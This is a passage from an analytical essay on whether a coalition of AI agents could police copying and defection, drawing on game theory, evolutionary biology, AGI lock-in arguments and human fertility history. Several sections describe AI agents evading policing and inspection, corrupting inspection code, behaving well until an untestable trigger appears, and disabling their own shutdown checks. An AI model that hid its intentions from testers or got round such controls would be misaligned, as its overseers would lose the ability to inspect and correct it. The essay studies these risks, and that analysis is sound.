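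Faking the signal brings no benefit in that game, because the best reply to the new protocol is to follow it. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, faking it would help the faker, as it did the settlers, so cooperation would last only until somebody copied the signal. A clique within a coalition could also use secret signals to favour its own members while seeming to obey the rules.

### Punishment, and who may punish

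Most coalitions would rely on penalties. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found that punishment can stabilise almost any norm if members also punish those who fail to punish. Suppose a member loses 1 unit by obeying a rule, but loses 5 in penalties by breaking it or letting a rule-breaker off. Once nearly everyone complies, each member does best to comply and be ready to punish. This is true even if the rule does no good, so penalties could maintain either a limit on copying or a duty to copy as fast as possible.

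The arrangement is weaker if lenient members aren't penalized. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that cooperators who never punish can benefit from without contributing. Even when nobody breaks the rule and strict members lose nothing by their willingness to punish, lenient members do just as well, so leniency can drift upward until defectors can enter. Sharing the work of punishment helps. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which groups sustain cooperation by punishing cheats collectively, if enough members take part.

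Whether punishment sustains cooperation depends on who may punish whom. García and Traulsen compare versions of a game in which five players may each pay 1 unit into a common pot. The game triples the pot and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.6 of each unit it pays in. Players may instead stay out and collect 1 unit. Cooperation is common in the long run if only contributors can punish, and they can punish only those who take part without paying. It also survives if players who take part can punish one another for any reason, as long as those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished. It collapses if all players, including those who stay out, can punish one another.

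A coalition would therefore want firm rules about who may impose penalties and for what, and its members would need to agree on what counts as an offence. García and Traulsen cite a model in which players could judge others' conduct by different standards. While everyone behaved alike, these differences did not affect payoffs, so the standards drifted and cooperation eventually collapsed.

### How much policing is enough

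Suppose the defectors in a coalition's territory multiply by 1 + s each period, the police then remove each one with probability d, and m hostile newcomers slip in. If there are N defectors now, next period there will be

N × (1 + s)(1 − d) + m.

The number of existing defectors falls only if (1 + s)(1 − d) is below 1. If it is, the total settles at m / (1 − (1 + s)(1 − d)). The table uses invented figures, with defectors growing 5% a period and one newcomer arriving each period.

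| Chance of removal per period | Growth factor after policing | Defectors in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | about 6 |
| 10% | 0.945 | about 18 |
| 5% | 0.9975 | 400 |
| 4% | 1.008 | no limit |

The break-even chance of removal is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. When the chance is only slightly higher than this, a small lapse in policing greatly increases the number of defectors at large. A chance slightly below break-even lets defectors accumulate, but slowly at first. With a 4% chance of removal, there are about 150 defectors after 100 periods, which might look manageable, but about 360,000 after 1,000.

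Persuading half of the newcomers to join the coalition would halve the number of defectors at any given time. But if the police catch too few defectors to offset their growth, this would only postpone the same outcome by about 87 periods. Fast copying steeply raises the share that the police must catch. If defectors double every day and the police inspect once a week, each inspection must catch more than 99.2% of them. A coalition would do better to limit defectors' growth, for instance by controlling the chips that copies need.

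The model treats all defectors as equally easy to catch, but selection would favor those that are harder to catch. Suppose one newcomer in a hundred hides well enough to face only a 4% chance of removal, while the rest face 10%. After about 343 periods, the well-hidden kind would outnumber the others and keep growing. The police must therefore improve their methods faster than defectors learn to evade them.

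Defectors may also corrupt the tools used for inspection. Assadi cites a 2015 contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, to write code that checks whether a state is dismantling real warheads. The code had to look honest to expert readers but accept fakes, so that a cheating state could keep more weapons than its treaty partner. The winning entry changed how many bytes of the measurements the program analysed, which let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. A programming language that allows formal proofs might have prevented this, but the parties could still misunderstand what had been proved.

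How many defectors a coalition can tolerate depends on what each can do. Eighteen agents that run a few illegal copies are a nuisance, but if each could release a weapon capable of killing everyone, the coalition would have to prevent defection, because removing defectors afterward would be too late.

### Where newcomers would come from

The most immediate newcomers would be agents from developers outside the agreement. Some of these agents might run on models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Suppose, for illustration, that the best of these models are three to six months behind the coalition's own.

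The value of such a lead depends on how fast the leader can grow. At 4% a year, three months of growth adds 1% to a coalition's resources. If resources double every four weeks, they multiply about nine and a half times in three months and 90 times in six. Followers would also need chips and electricity to turn an equally capable model into an equally powerful population. But anyone can copy and retrain a model with downloadable weights, so no single developer could sign a treaty on behalf of all the model's descendants.

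Copies beyond the coalition's reach would be harder to count. A stolen or forgotten file can sit on a disk for years without using power or attracting attention, so a coalition could shut down every running copy and still miss it. Groups that left for space before the agreement took effect would also be out of reach. Any other civilisations would have developed outside the coalition's control.

Many newcomers might be willing to join on fair terms. Others, such as agents with locust-like values, would not, and Carlsmith compares cooperating with them unconditionally to cooperating with a leopard. A member of his audience proposed a narrow rule allowing any values except locust-like ones. Carlsmith replied that this would make the problem easier only for someone who had checked all the other ways a set of values might gain an advantage and had found few dangerous ones.

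Another listener observed that the first such agents would probably be only partly locust-like. A coalition could recognise an agent that burns galaxies for fun, but it would struggle to decide how much ambition to permit in an ordinary, industrious one. A low limit would exclude harmless agents and make enemies of them, while under a high limit selection would favour agents just below it.

### Holding resources against outsiders

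A coalition would not need to police outsiders if defence had a large advantage over attack, or a smaller advantage and the danger were temporary. Suppose an attacker must spend 100 units of resources to overcome each unit spent on defence, and the coalition spends a tenth of its resources on defence. The coalition is then safe until an outsider has ten times its resources. If the two start with equal resources and the coalition grows 3% a year while the outsider grows 4%, that takes about 238 years. If the coalition's resources double every four weeks and the outsider's every three, it takes about 40 weeks.

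A finite advantage is enough to contain an outsider if growth stops before the outsider can overcome it. Once every reachable resource has an owner who can keep it, the outsider cannot become ten times as rich. Christiano's patient agents could wait until then, but Assadi is unsure that people would give up consumption for so long.

Spreading into space could strengthen defence, because distances are vast and whoever reaches a star first could fortify it with a small fraction of the resources an attack would require. Assadi notes that over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, and no outsider could then cross between them.

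Over shorter periods, distance protects defectors too. Suppose a colony ten light-years away breaks the agreement. The news takes ten years to reach the coalition, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another twenty to reach the colony. In those thirty years the defectors' resources would more than triple at 4% a year, and a population that doubled every few weeks would have filled the colony's planetary system long before the fleet arrived. The coalition would have to send police along with the settlers and trust those police to enforce the agreement.

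The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who put the chance of defensive advantage in space at about 80% acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge incoming projectiles, so defenders might have to build less efficient ones. An attacker might also be able to make stars explode or set off other destructive chain reactions. The commenter gave roughly a 40% chance that agents in this universe could trigger something like vacuum decay, a collapse of space.

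The commenter used "defensive advantage" to mean that whoever reaches resources first can easily hold them against others who want them. The 80% estimate therefore excludes vacuum decay, which gives nobody any resources. A coalition that planned to ignore outsiders would need defence to be easy and no vacuum-decay weapon to exist. If the two conditions were independent, the chance of meeting both would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That figure depends on one person's optimistic guess, and Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour attack or defence.

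### Closing the door before rivals exist

If a coalition cannot rely on defence, it could try to prevent rivals from arising. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that this would be feasible for an institution that already had uncontested military and economic dominance. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else's, and use them to watch for weapons of mass destruction, competitors of similar strength, and attempts to leave for uninhabited parts of space. The surveillance would cost little relative to the institution's wealth. The main exception is an alien civilisation, which might already be stronger than the institution when they met.

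The argument concerns what such an institution could do, not whether one will exist. It also assumes a lot at the start, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution meant to last millions of years and give it the means to defend itself. A coalition of one company's agents, a few months ahead of its nearest rival, would have far less power than that unless it could grow extremely fast, and governments and other laboratories would have strong reasons to stop it. A coalition that included most of the leading developers and the states that control their chips would have a much easier task, because few outsiders would have the resources to run a rival population.

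A coalition has only a limited time in which to restrict settlement. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of many independent groups sending out waves of colonists in different directions, after which global coordination could become permanently impossible. Until then, a coalition can still admit new members or fix a bad rule, but afterwards any group it missed may found a competing civilisation.

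Delaying an agreement also changes which agents sign it. Suppose a trait that makes agents slightly more ruthless lets them multiply 5% more in each generation, and 1% of agents have it at first. After 10 generations the share is only 1.6%, but after 100 it is 57%, and after 200 it is over 99%. An agreement made after 200 generations might contain newcomers well but preserve little that the first population cared about. Since AI systems may produce successors quickly, 200 generations could pass in a few years.

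Signing very early is also risky, because the parties may be unable to verify one another's code and may bind themselves to terms they later regret, as in the commitment races Kokotajlo described. They could reduce these risks with a temporary agreement that limits copying and bans departures into space while they negotiate lasting terms. This agreement would still need enough policing to keep defectors below the break-even point, but only until negotiations ended. Members could check much of one another's compliance by counting chips and launches, without inspecting code.

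## Whether members of a coalition would keep their values

A coalition can count chips and launches to check whether its members are obeying the agreement today, but those counts cannot show whether members will still want to obey it in a thousand years. Value drift could lead members who signed honestly to defect later. It could also affect the inspectors, whose loyalty the earlier policing calculation assumed.

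### The case for stability

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that software could preserve its aims far longer than any human institution has. Storing the aims is the easier part. Digital data consist of discrete symbols, so a machine can compare several copies and correct any symbol where one copy differs from the rest. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and a machine compares the copies daily and keeps the majority value. With three copies of a petabyte (a million gigabytes), about two million bits would be wrong after a billion years. With five copies, the chance of any wrong bit would be about 1 in 10,000.

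Similar methods protect calculations. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much per step as one of a million.

An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the coalition would keep copies all over the world, and only a global disaster could erase them all. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation this century. At that rate, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. Machines should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by raising dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power.

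A coalition would also need to know what its aims imply in situations its founders never imagined. Written rules are a poor guide, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible how it applies to new technologies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing whole minds. Suppose a treaty limits the number of copies each member may run, and centuries later agents share so many parts that nobody is sure what counts as a copy. The coalition could start up the archived minds of the founders' representatives, whose values would not have drifted in storage, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

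The way someone explains a case can still influence the ruling, so the coalition could start many copies of each judge, give them the arguments in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions. If the verdict depends on the order, the judges have made a mistake by their own standards. A fresh copy could also hear a summary of what a better-informed copy now wants, and object if doing it would break a rule that neither copy had ever wanted broken.

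Agents doing everyday work need more experience than a newly started judge has. The coalition could return many of them to a saved state, as Shulman proposed for inspectors. It could also have less experienced agents supervise the rest and keep testing everyone's loyalty in simulated crises. If the testers are at least as capable as the agent being tested, they can spot any clue that would reveal the test.

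Testers cannot simulate some situations. For example, an agent could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of a particular very large number. The agent can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers who can't find them can't include them in a test. The proposed remedy is to supervise any agent that receives such an unprecedented input and to search its internal computations for hidden intentions.

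### How confident its proponents are

Given all these methods, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by not changing at all. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% for this fairly robust.

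These judgements are about what is feasible. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, that people have time to develop the stabilising technology, and that people solve the alignment problem, which here means the problem of how to build AI that reliably pursues an intended goal.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that last problem to be easier for a dominant institution. It could use AI of roughly human ability, spend heavily on understanding it, and forbid anyone to run more powerful but less reliable systems. A coalition with strong outside competitors would lose much of this advantage, since it might lose to them if it used slow and careful methods.

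### Learning can change a perfect copy

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a correctly running program can still change itself as it learns. If an agent's values are mixed up with the rest of its mind, as Hanson suspects, new experience can shift them. Even if a coalition copied an agent perfectly, the copy's aims could then change over a century of work. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

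An agent's goal can also change in effect while its wording stays the same. Suppose an agent must protect every existing person, and then learns that two minds can merge and later separate into three. It has to decide how many persons there were at each stage, and two agents that began with the same goal may decide differently. A freshly started judge avoids the drift that comes from long service, but a judge started after ten thousand years might need to learn so much about the world that the briefing could change its values.

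Taking a majority vote among copies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose eleven copies act as judges, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case. The majority is then wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that a bad argument fools all of them, the majority is wrong slightly more than 1% of the time, and adding a million more copies barely helps. Copies of one mind are especially likely to share a weakness. Judges with different designs would share fewer mistakes, though they might also disagree about what the treaty was for.

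As a last resort, a cautious institution could avoid any argument known to unsettle its judges. It could even stop all work on philosophy and technology. Incoherent values might then survive because nobody was allowed to examine them. But a society that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable.

Many agents would also want to change their minds for good reasons, so a coalition would have to distinguish value drift from learning. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that all institutions willing to think hard about philosophy might end up behaving similarly. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve very different values.

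Specialised copies may also develop different values, as Hanson warned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that each worker only needs to want to do what the central judges would recommend, and to ask when unsure, rather than carry the full set of values. Supervisors could check this more easily than they could compare two complicated sets of values. The coalition would then depend heavily on its judges, so it would want several groups of them to settle their disagreements before anyone acted on a ruling.

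Frequent resets might also harm the agents, if they have feelings. A coalition formed to protect friendship and art would partly defeat its purpose if it erased its members' memories every evening. It might reset only its enforcement agents and design them so that resets do them no harm, if that is possible.

Even an agent whose values never change may abandon the agreement. *Until the stars burn out*, a forum post on how long such arrangements might last, points out that a smarter AI could become more willing to end an arrangement it maintains only as a means to something else, just as people might give up factory farming once technology makes it unnecessary. Likewise, an agent that limits its copying only to avoid war may drop the limit once it finds another way to stay safe. Stable values therefore protect the agreement best when members value the agreement itself, or when nothing else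 would serve their aims as well.

### Slow correction between stars

As Millidge observed, signals between stars are so slow that a mind would have to send out separate successors and trust them to think for themselves.

Sending a message to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and getting a reply would take nearly nine years. Across the whole galaxy it would take about 200,000 years, some 22,000 times as long. If values drift at random, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so the values of a colony on the far side of the galaxy would drift about 150 times as far before a correction arrived as those of a colony at Alpha Centauri. If selection pushes values steadily in one direction, they would drift about 22,000 times as far.

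Millidge concludes that how fast values drift determines how far a realm with one set of values can extend. A mind might not launch a probe if it expected the probe's values to change too much. But outsiders might take the distant stars if the coalition stayed at home, so staying works only if the coalition can prevent others from leaving or doesn't mind losing those resources.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more optimistic. If each expedition carries well-protected values and its own means of correcting errors, it doesn't need guidance from home. Colonies that had developed different methods could settle their differences with a procedure chosen before they separated. A society that only wanted to outlast the Sun could occupy a few neighbouring systems, where messages take a few years to arrive. On longer journeys, whether a colony kept its values would depend on whether it could correct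 its own judgement without outside help.

### Mind cancer, and what cells have lost

A member that drifts towards valuing its own reproduction is especially dangerous because its copies multiply. Millidge calls this danger "mind cancer". He expects alignment to defend a larger mind against it, but he offers the idea as speculation and doesn't work out the details.

The same problem is enormous in bodies, and evolution has produced several defences against it. Godfrey-Smith quotes an estimate by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that a human body contains about ten trillion cells and carries out a trillion cell divisions a day. At ordinary mutation rates, every possible single-letter change to the genome occurs somewhere in the body hundreds of times a day. Cells also pass on their mutations when they divide, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

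Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls the cells of a body like ours partly "de-Darwinized", meaning that they have lost some of the features that would make selection among them significant. A person's cells are all very similar because they descend from one fertilised egg. Most of them also lie outside the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so any advantage they gain over their neighbours ends when the body dies. Michod (2022) describes a separate germ line and the policing of cells as the first functions that truly belong to a multicellular group rather than to its individual cells.

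The equivalent of a germ line for a coalition of AI agents would be an archive from which all new populations had to start. Working agents could change as they learned, but none could pass those changes to the next population. The archive would need the strictest protection, because a flaw there would affect every agent.

### Starting again from a single cell

Most multicellular organisms develop from a single cell, a stage biologists call a bottleneck. A mutant cell may do well in one body by living off healthier neighbours, but if it founds the next body, every cell there inherits its defects. The mutants then have no healthier neighbours to live off, and their bodies leave fewer descendants.

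Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested this protection in a bread mould. They grew sixteen populations from single-celled spores and transferred new spores to fresh food 31 times. In eight populations, neighbouring colonies could fuse and share their resources. The other eight came from a mutant that couldn't fuse, so each colony's cells remained close relatives.

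The populations that couldn't fuse still produced about as many spores as their ancestor. Spore production fell in all eight populations that could fuse, to a third on average. These populations now contained cheating strains, which put less into growing the shared body and took resources from colonies that put in more. Two of these strains, grown alone, produced about 1/7 and 1/64 as many spores as the ancestor. After ten more transfers, cheaters had completely taken over one population and coexisted with cooperators in the other seven.

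Every population passed through single spores, so the bottleneck alone wasn't enough. Fusion brought different lineages back together and undid the bottleneck's benefit. A coalition might have the same problem if it started every team of agents from one tested file and then let the teams freely exchange the skills they learned. To avoid this, it would have to test each exchanged part or give up some useful learning. Blocking fusion didn't end all cheating. Some populations that couldn't fuse also contained low-yield strains, which may have fed on substances that leaked from their neighbours.

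### Police who would cheat if they could

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. The biologist Kirk Visscher estimated in 1989 that in colonies with a queen, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

The workers don't need to be selfless for this to happen. On the standard measure, a worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5 and to a son of the queen 0.25. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, the average for another worker's son is only 0.15. Selection therefore favours workers that destroy one another's eggs, even though each would gain by laying her own. If the queen had mated only once, the figure for another worker's son would be 0.375, and this reason for policing would disappear.

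Members of an AI coalition could police one another even if each were tempted to cheat, as long as each would lose more from the others' cheating than from a strict rule. The coalition wouldn't need every member to be perfectly loyal, but it would need to stop members from forming groups whose members ignored one another's cheating.

### The majority of the genome against a few genes

Conflict also occurs within a single genome. Some genes increase their own transmission by distorting an organism's traits, for example by making it produce too many daughters. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that the other genes would act as a "parliament" and suppress them, since most genes are passed on less when the organism does badly.

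*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models this idea mathematically. In the models, a suppressor spreads whenever it harms the organism less than the distortion does. A weak distorter can escape suppression, but it does little damage. Because stronger distorters transmit themselves better, selection tends to favor them until they do enough harm for suppressors to spread.

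If new distorters and suppressors keep arising, and suppression is worthwhile, the average distortion over time is approximately

k × [θ / (1 − θ)] × (ρ_D / ρ_S)

Here k is the strength of a distorter, and θ is the fraction of the genome that gains from the distortion. Each gene produces new distorters at rate ρ_D and new suppressors at rate ρ_S. Genome size cancels out because a larger genome produces more of both. Scott and West estimate that θ is about 0.1% to 4% in several real cases. If the two rates are equal and θ is 4%, suppression reduces the average distortion to about 4% of its unsuppressed level. If θ is 50%, suppression doesn't reduce distortion on average.

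If the same formula held for a coalition, a faction of 4% that invented tricks ten times as fast as the rest invented countermeasures would do ten times as much damage. The formula also assumes that the majority can produce and spread effective suppressors. A majority that couldn't recognise a cheat would provide little protection.

One measured example is Segregation Distorter, a selfish set of genes in fruit flies that kills sperm carrying a competing version of its chromosome. In some crosses, nearly all of a male's offspring inherit it instead of half. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025), Chang, Handler and colleagues tested 88 strains from North Carolina that carried the distorter's target. Something in the genome weakened the effect in 74 of them (84%), although the paper's abstract gives a lower count of strains with suppressors, 52 out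 of 90. The distorter is present in most populations worldwide but stays below 10% in each. In one set of crosses, males that carried it fathered about 225 offspring if they also had a particular suppressor and 104 if they didn't.

Suppression doesn't always eliminate cheats. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that appear to have persisted at stable levels in natural populations, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over completely. A coalition might likewise have to live with a permanent minority of cheats.

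### Cells that destroy themselves

In 2015 Lisa Abegglen, Joshua Schiffman and colleagues estimated that cancer kills about 5% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of people, even though elephants are larger and so have more cells that could become cancerous. Elephants have at least 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps a cell with damaged DNA stop dividing or destroy itself, while people have one. After a dose of radiation, about 15% of elephant cells self-destructed, roughly twice the share of human cells.

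This comparison shows how a larger body might offset its greater risk, though it doesn't prove that the extra copies explain the low death rate. An AI coalition could require agents to shut down when they fail a check on their own code, and let several independent programs trigger the shutdown. This would work best among agents that don't mind being shut down, such as the members of Shulman's superorganisms. A corrupted agent might disable the check, as many tumours disable TP53, so outside inspection would still be necessary.

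### Why bodies are an imperfect model

None of these defences required foresight, and some have lasted a very long time. Godfrey-Smith dates the capture of the cells that became mitochondria, which supply most animal cells with energy, to perhaps 1.5 billion years ago. Mitochondria still reproduce, but they have lost much of their independence. Multicellular organisms have evolved from single-celled ancestors more than 20 times, and *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* notes that most of them either pass through a single-cell bottleneck or are otherwise clonal. Selection among the parts of a group therefore need not destroy the group.

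But selection continued among the groups themselves. Bodies that controlled their cells poorly left fewer offspring, so better controls evolved. A coalition that included everyone would lack that pressure, which is why Hanson worries that it would rot. Its members would have to use foresight to notice and repair any decay. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could make this easier by first aiming to remain stable for a few decades, learning from its mistakes, and extending the period as its methods improved.

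Bodies also need to suppress selection among their cells for only a limited time. Most human cancers appear after people have had their children, and each child starts from a single cell. A coalition that intended to last forever would have to keep controlling its members as they aged, or regularly rebuild itself from its archive.

The cells in a body also give up nearly all their independence. Millidge points out that a liver cell can specialise completely because other cells provide for its needs, and that minds within a larger mind might do the same. Agents that joined a coalition to keep their own ways of life would probably reject that bargain. He also suggests that minds could join more loosely, uniting for a particular task and then separating, as slime mould cells gather to reproduce and then disperse. But organisms that form by gathering lack the protection of a common single-cell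 origin, and *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* reports that a social amoeba evolving among less related cells lost the ability to build its shared fruiting body. A coalition of independent agents would have to compensate with more inspection.

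## What human societies have managed

The cells in a body restrain one another without understanding natural selection. Humans are the only species known to have understood it and acted against what it favors, most clearly by having fewer children than they could raise. They have also sometimes agreed to limit competition among themselves, with mixed results.

### Rebellion by contraception

The biologist Richard Dawkins writes in *The Selfish Gene* that our brains are independent enough of our genes to rebel against them, and that we do so "in a small way every time we use contraception" (quoted in Grunberg's *Rebellion*). A strong desire for sex spread among our ancestors because it led to children. Contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children.

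Few couples who limit the size of their families are thinking about evolution. They are planning their own lives, and may want a career, a larger home or more time for the children they already have. Selection continues among families because some couples still have many more children than others.

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, had already explained why he expected such restraint to fail. The Spectator's *A Depressing World* (1952) summarised the argument in his 1952 book *The Next Million Years* that if the birth rate fell in one region, unrestrained growth elsewhere would make up the difference. In *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, Darwin (1953) defended a second argument, about instincts. People differ, he argued, in how much they want children for their own sake. This difference mattered little while sex produced children anyway, but with contraception,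 the people who most want children will have the most, and their children will tend to share the wish.

Darwin thought this would take thousands of years and would be so painless that hardly anyone would notice. He called birth control a palliative, like a drug that eases an old patient's last years. A creed that forbade birth control would also gain followers, because most children adopt their parents' creed. He granted that his argument about instincts would fail if contraception did not make families smaller, as seemed true in the United States at the time.

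In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin applied the argument to every kind of voluntary restraint. He described herdsmen who share a pasture. Each one keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin argued that appealing to their consciences makes matters worse in the long run, because those who respond will leave fewer successors than those who don't. He thought this was true whether children got their attitudes from genes or from upbringing.

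Conscience can survive if children also learn restraint from people other than their parents, though it may not stop population growth. Suppose half of all couples heed an appeal for restraint and have two children, while the rest have three. If children always copy their parents, the restrained share falls from 50% to under 2% in ten generations. If one in five children from the larger families takes up restraint, the restrained share instead rises to 60% and stays there, but the population still grows by a fifth each generation.

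Hardin's own remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", modeled on taxes and parking meters. He wanted societies to give up the freedom to have as many children as one likes.

### What happened to fertility

Women worldwide had an average of about five children in 1950, according to Abraham's *Global fertility crisis*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the figure at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 now. Fertility in more than half of all countries and areas is below 2.1, roughly the replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the last. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that a quarter of the world's people live in countries whose populations have already peaked.

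Hardin wrote that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for long. Several have since stopped growing, most without the compulsion he thought necessary, although China limited many couples to one child for decades.

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) found, using Swedish family records, that the descendants of small families did better socially but were fewer in number. The parents were therefore acting against the direction of selection. This is evidence against the idea that small families are a hidden strategy, in which parents invest more in each child and end up with more grandchildren. Not all of the decline in fertility is deliberate, however. Abraham cites a UN report in which nearly one in five people across 14 countries expected to have no children or fewer than they wanted.

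### Adding inheritance to the forecasts

UN forecasters had assumed that once a country completes the shift to small families, its fertility moves around a long-term average. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, replaced that assumption with a standard equation for selection on an inherited trait:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

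Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in. θ is larger than f because large families contain more of the children. For example, if half of women have one child and half have three, f is 2, but three quarters of the children grow up in families of three, so θ is 2.5. Heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation in family size that is due to genetic differences.

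Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, which makes θ equal to f + 1. They set h² at 0.3, the middle of the usual estimates of 0.2 to 0.4. Selection then adds 0.3 children per woman each generation, whatever the starting fertility. If a generation lasts 30 years, a country with a fertility of 1.6 would return to 2.1 in about 50 years.

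In their median forecast, world fertility in 2100 is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and population 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. They put the chance that world population stabilises this century below 5%. They also cite twin studies that support Darwin's reasoning. Among Danish women, the heritability of family size was close to zero before the shift to small families and rose as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it, presumably because people could then act on differences in what they wanted.

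Collins and Page warned that cultural change could speed up or slow down the rebound. So far, forecasts have moved away from a rebound and towards an earlier population peak. The UN now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, whereas a decade earlier it gave a peak this century only about a 30% chance (*WPP2024 Key Messages*, 2024). In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the peak at 2056 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). According to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026), they expect a peak of about 9 billion and found a downward trend in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of long-term stabilisation in any of them.

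### Why inheritance may not be enough

In *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) accept that people from large families tend to have large families themselves, but give two reasons why the population could still shrink.

One is that a group can have higher fertility than others without having high fertility. In 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, women born later had fewer children by the age of 30. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and found that fertility was falling in every group. If fertility falls below replacement even in the most fertile group, the population will shrink whichever group comes to dominate it.

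The other is that some children leave. Let F be the number of daughters that a woman in the high-fertility group has, and p the chance that a daughter stays in the group. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1.

In their main example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and the rest have 0.33. Four fifths of the high-fertility women's daughters also have high fertility, as do a quarter of the other women's daughters. High-fertility women come to make up about three quarters of the population, but it still shrinks by about 1.3% a generation.

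This result is sensitive to the numbers. If the high-fertility group kept 85% of its daughters instead of 80%, the population would grow by about 4% a generation. Selection could also act on loyalty, because a group that keeps more of its children outgrows an equally fertile group that keeps fewer.

Both papers discuss a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility spreads quickly by imitation. Eventually, people who resist the new way of life make up most of the population, and fertility recovers. The decline can continue only if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing, each adopted by some of the people who resisted the one before.

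### The Hutterites and the Amish

Groups that forbid or discourage birth control are the closest thing to a test. The most famous are the Hutterites, a Christian sect who live in farming colonies in North America and hold their property in common. In the 1950s the sociologists Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer reported that the Hutterites had grown from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, or about 4.3% a year, and that married women had around ten children on average. At that growth rate there would now be about 200,000 Hutterites, but there are roughly 50,000 because their families are about half as large as they were. Women marry later, and some use birth control despite the rules. The colonies also have a reason not to grow too fast, since founding a new one takes a lot of land and machinery.

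The Amish are better evidence for Darwin. They grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today, doubling roughly every 20 years. Amish women have about six children each, or three per parent, and about 85% of those children stay, so p × F is about 0.85 × 3 = 2.55, far above the break-even point. At that rate of doubling, the Amish would number about 400 million in two centuries, though a similar projection made for the Hutterites in 1950 would have been badly wrong.

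Participants in this debate agree that people have cut their fertility far below what they could support, and that family size is partly inherited. They disagree about whether the effect of inheritance will eventually outweigh that of cultural change. Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?* presents both the forecasts of a rebound and research suggesting that, without heritability, fertility could keep falling far below replacement. A few generations of decline cannot refute Darwin's argument, which concerned hundreds of generations.

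AI agents would have much less time. Three hundred generations take humans about 9,000 years, but would take agents that copied themselves daily only ten months. The agents would also lose the protection that Arenberg and colleagues describe. A program that makes one copy of itself and keeps running has an F of 2, so its lineage shrinks only if fewer than half of the resulting programs keep its habits, and with exact copying nearly all of them would.

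Exact copying could also help a coalition. In an essay in *Zygon*, Hardin argued that "not even God can make altruism persist", because random mutation never stops and will eventually produce selfish individuals. In software, error correction could nearly eliminate such mutation, which would leave learning and newcomers as the main dangers.

### Taking turns at Alanya

People use birth control without any agreement, but the Turkish fishers whom Ostrom described reached one. By the early 1970s, about a hundred of them worked from small boats off Alanya, and they fought over the best places to set their nets. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a system of rotating through named spots.

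Every September the fishers listed who was eligible and drew lots for starting spots. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day until May. Because the fish migrate along the coast, this gave every boat a similar chance at the good spots. The fishers left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police but rarely needed their help, since anyone who cheated would be in another crew's spot.

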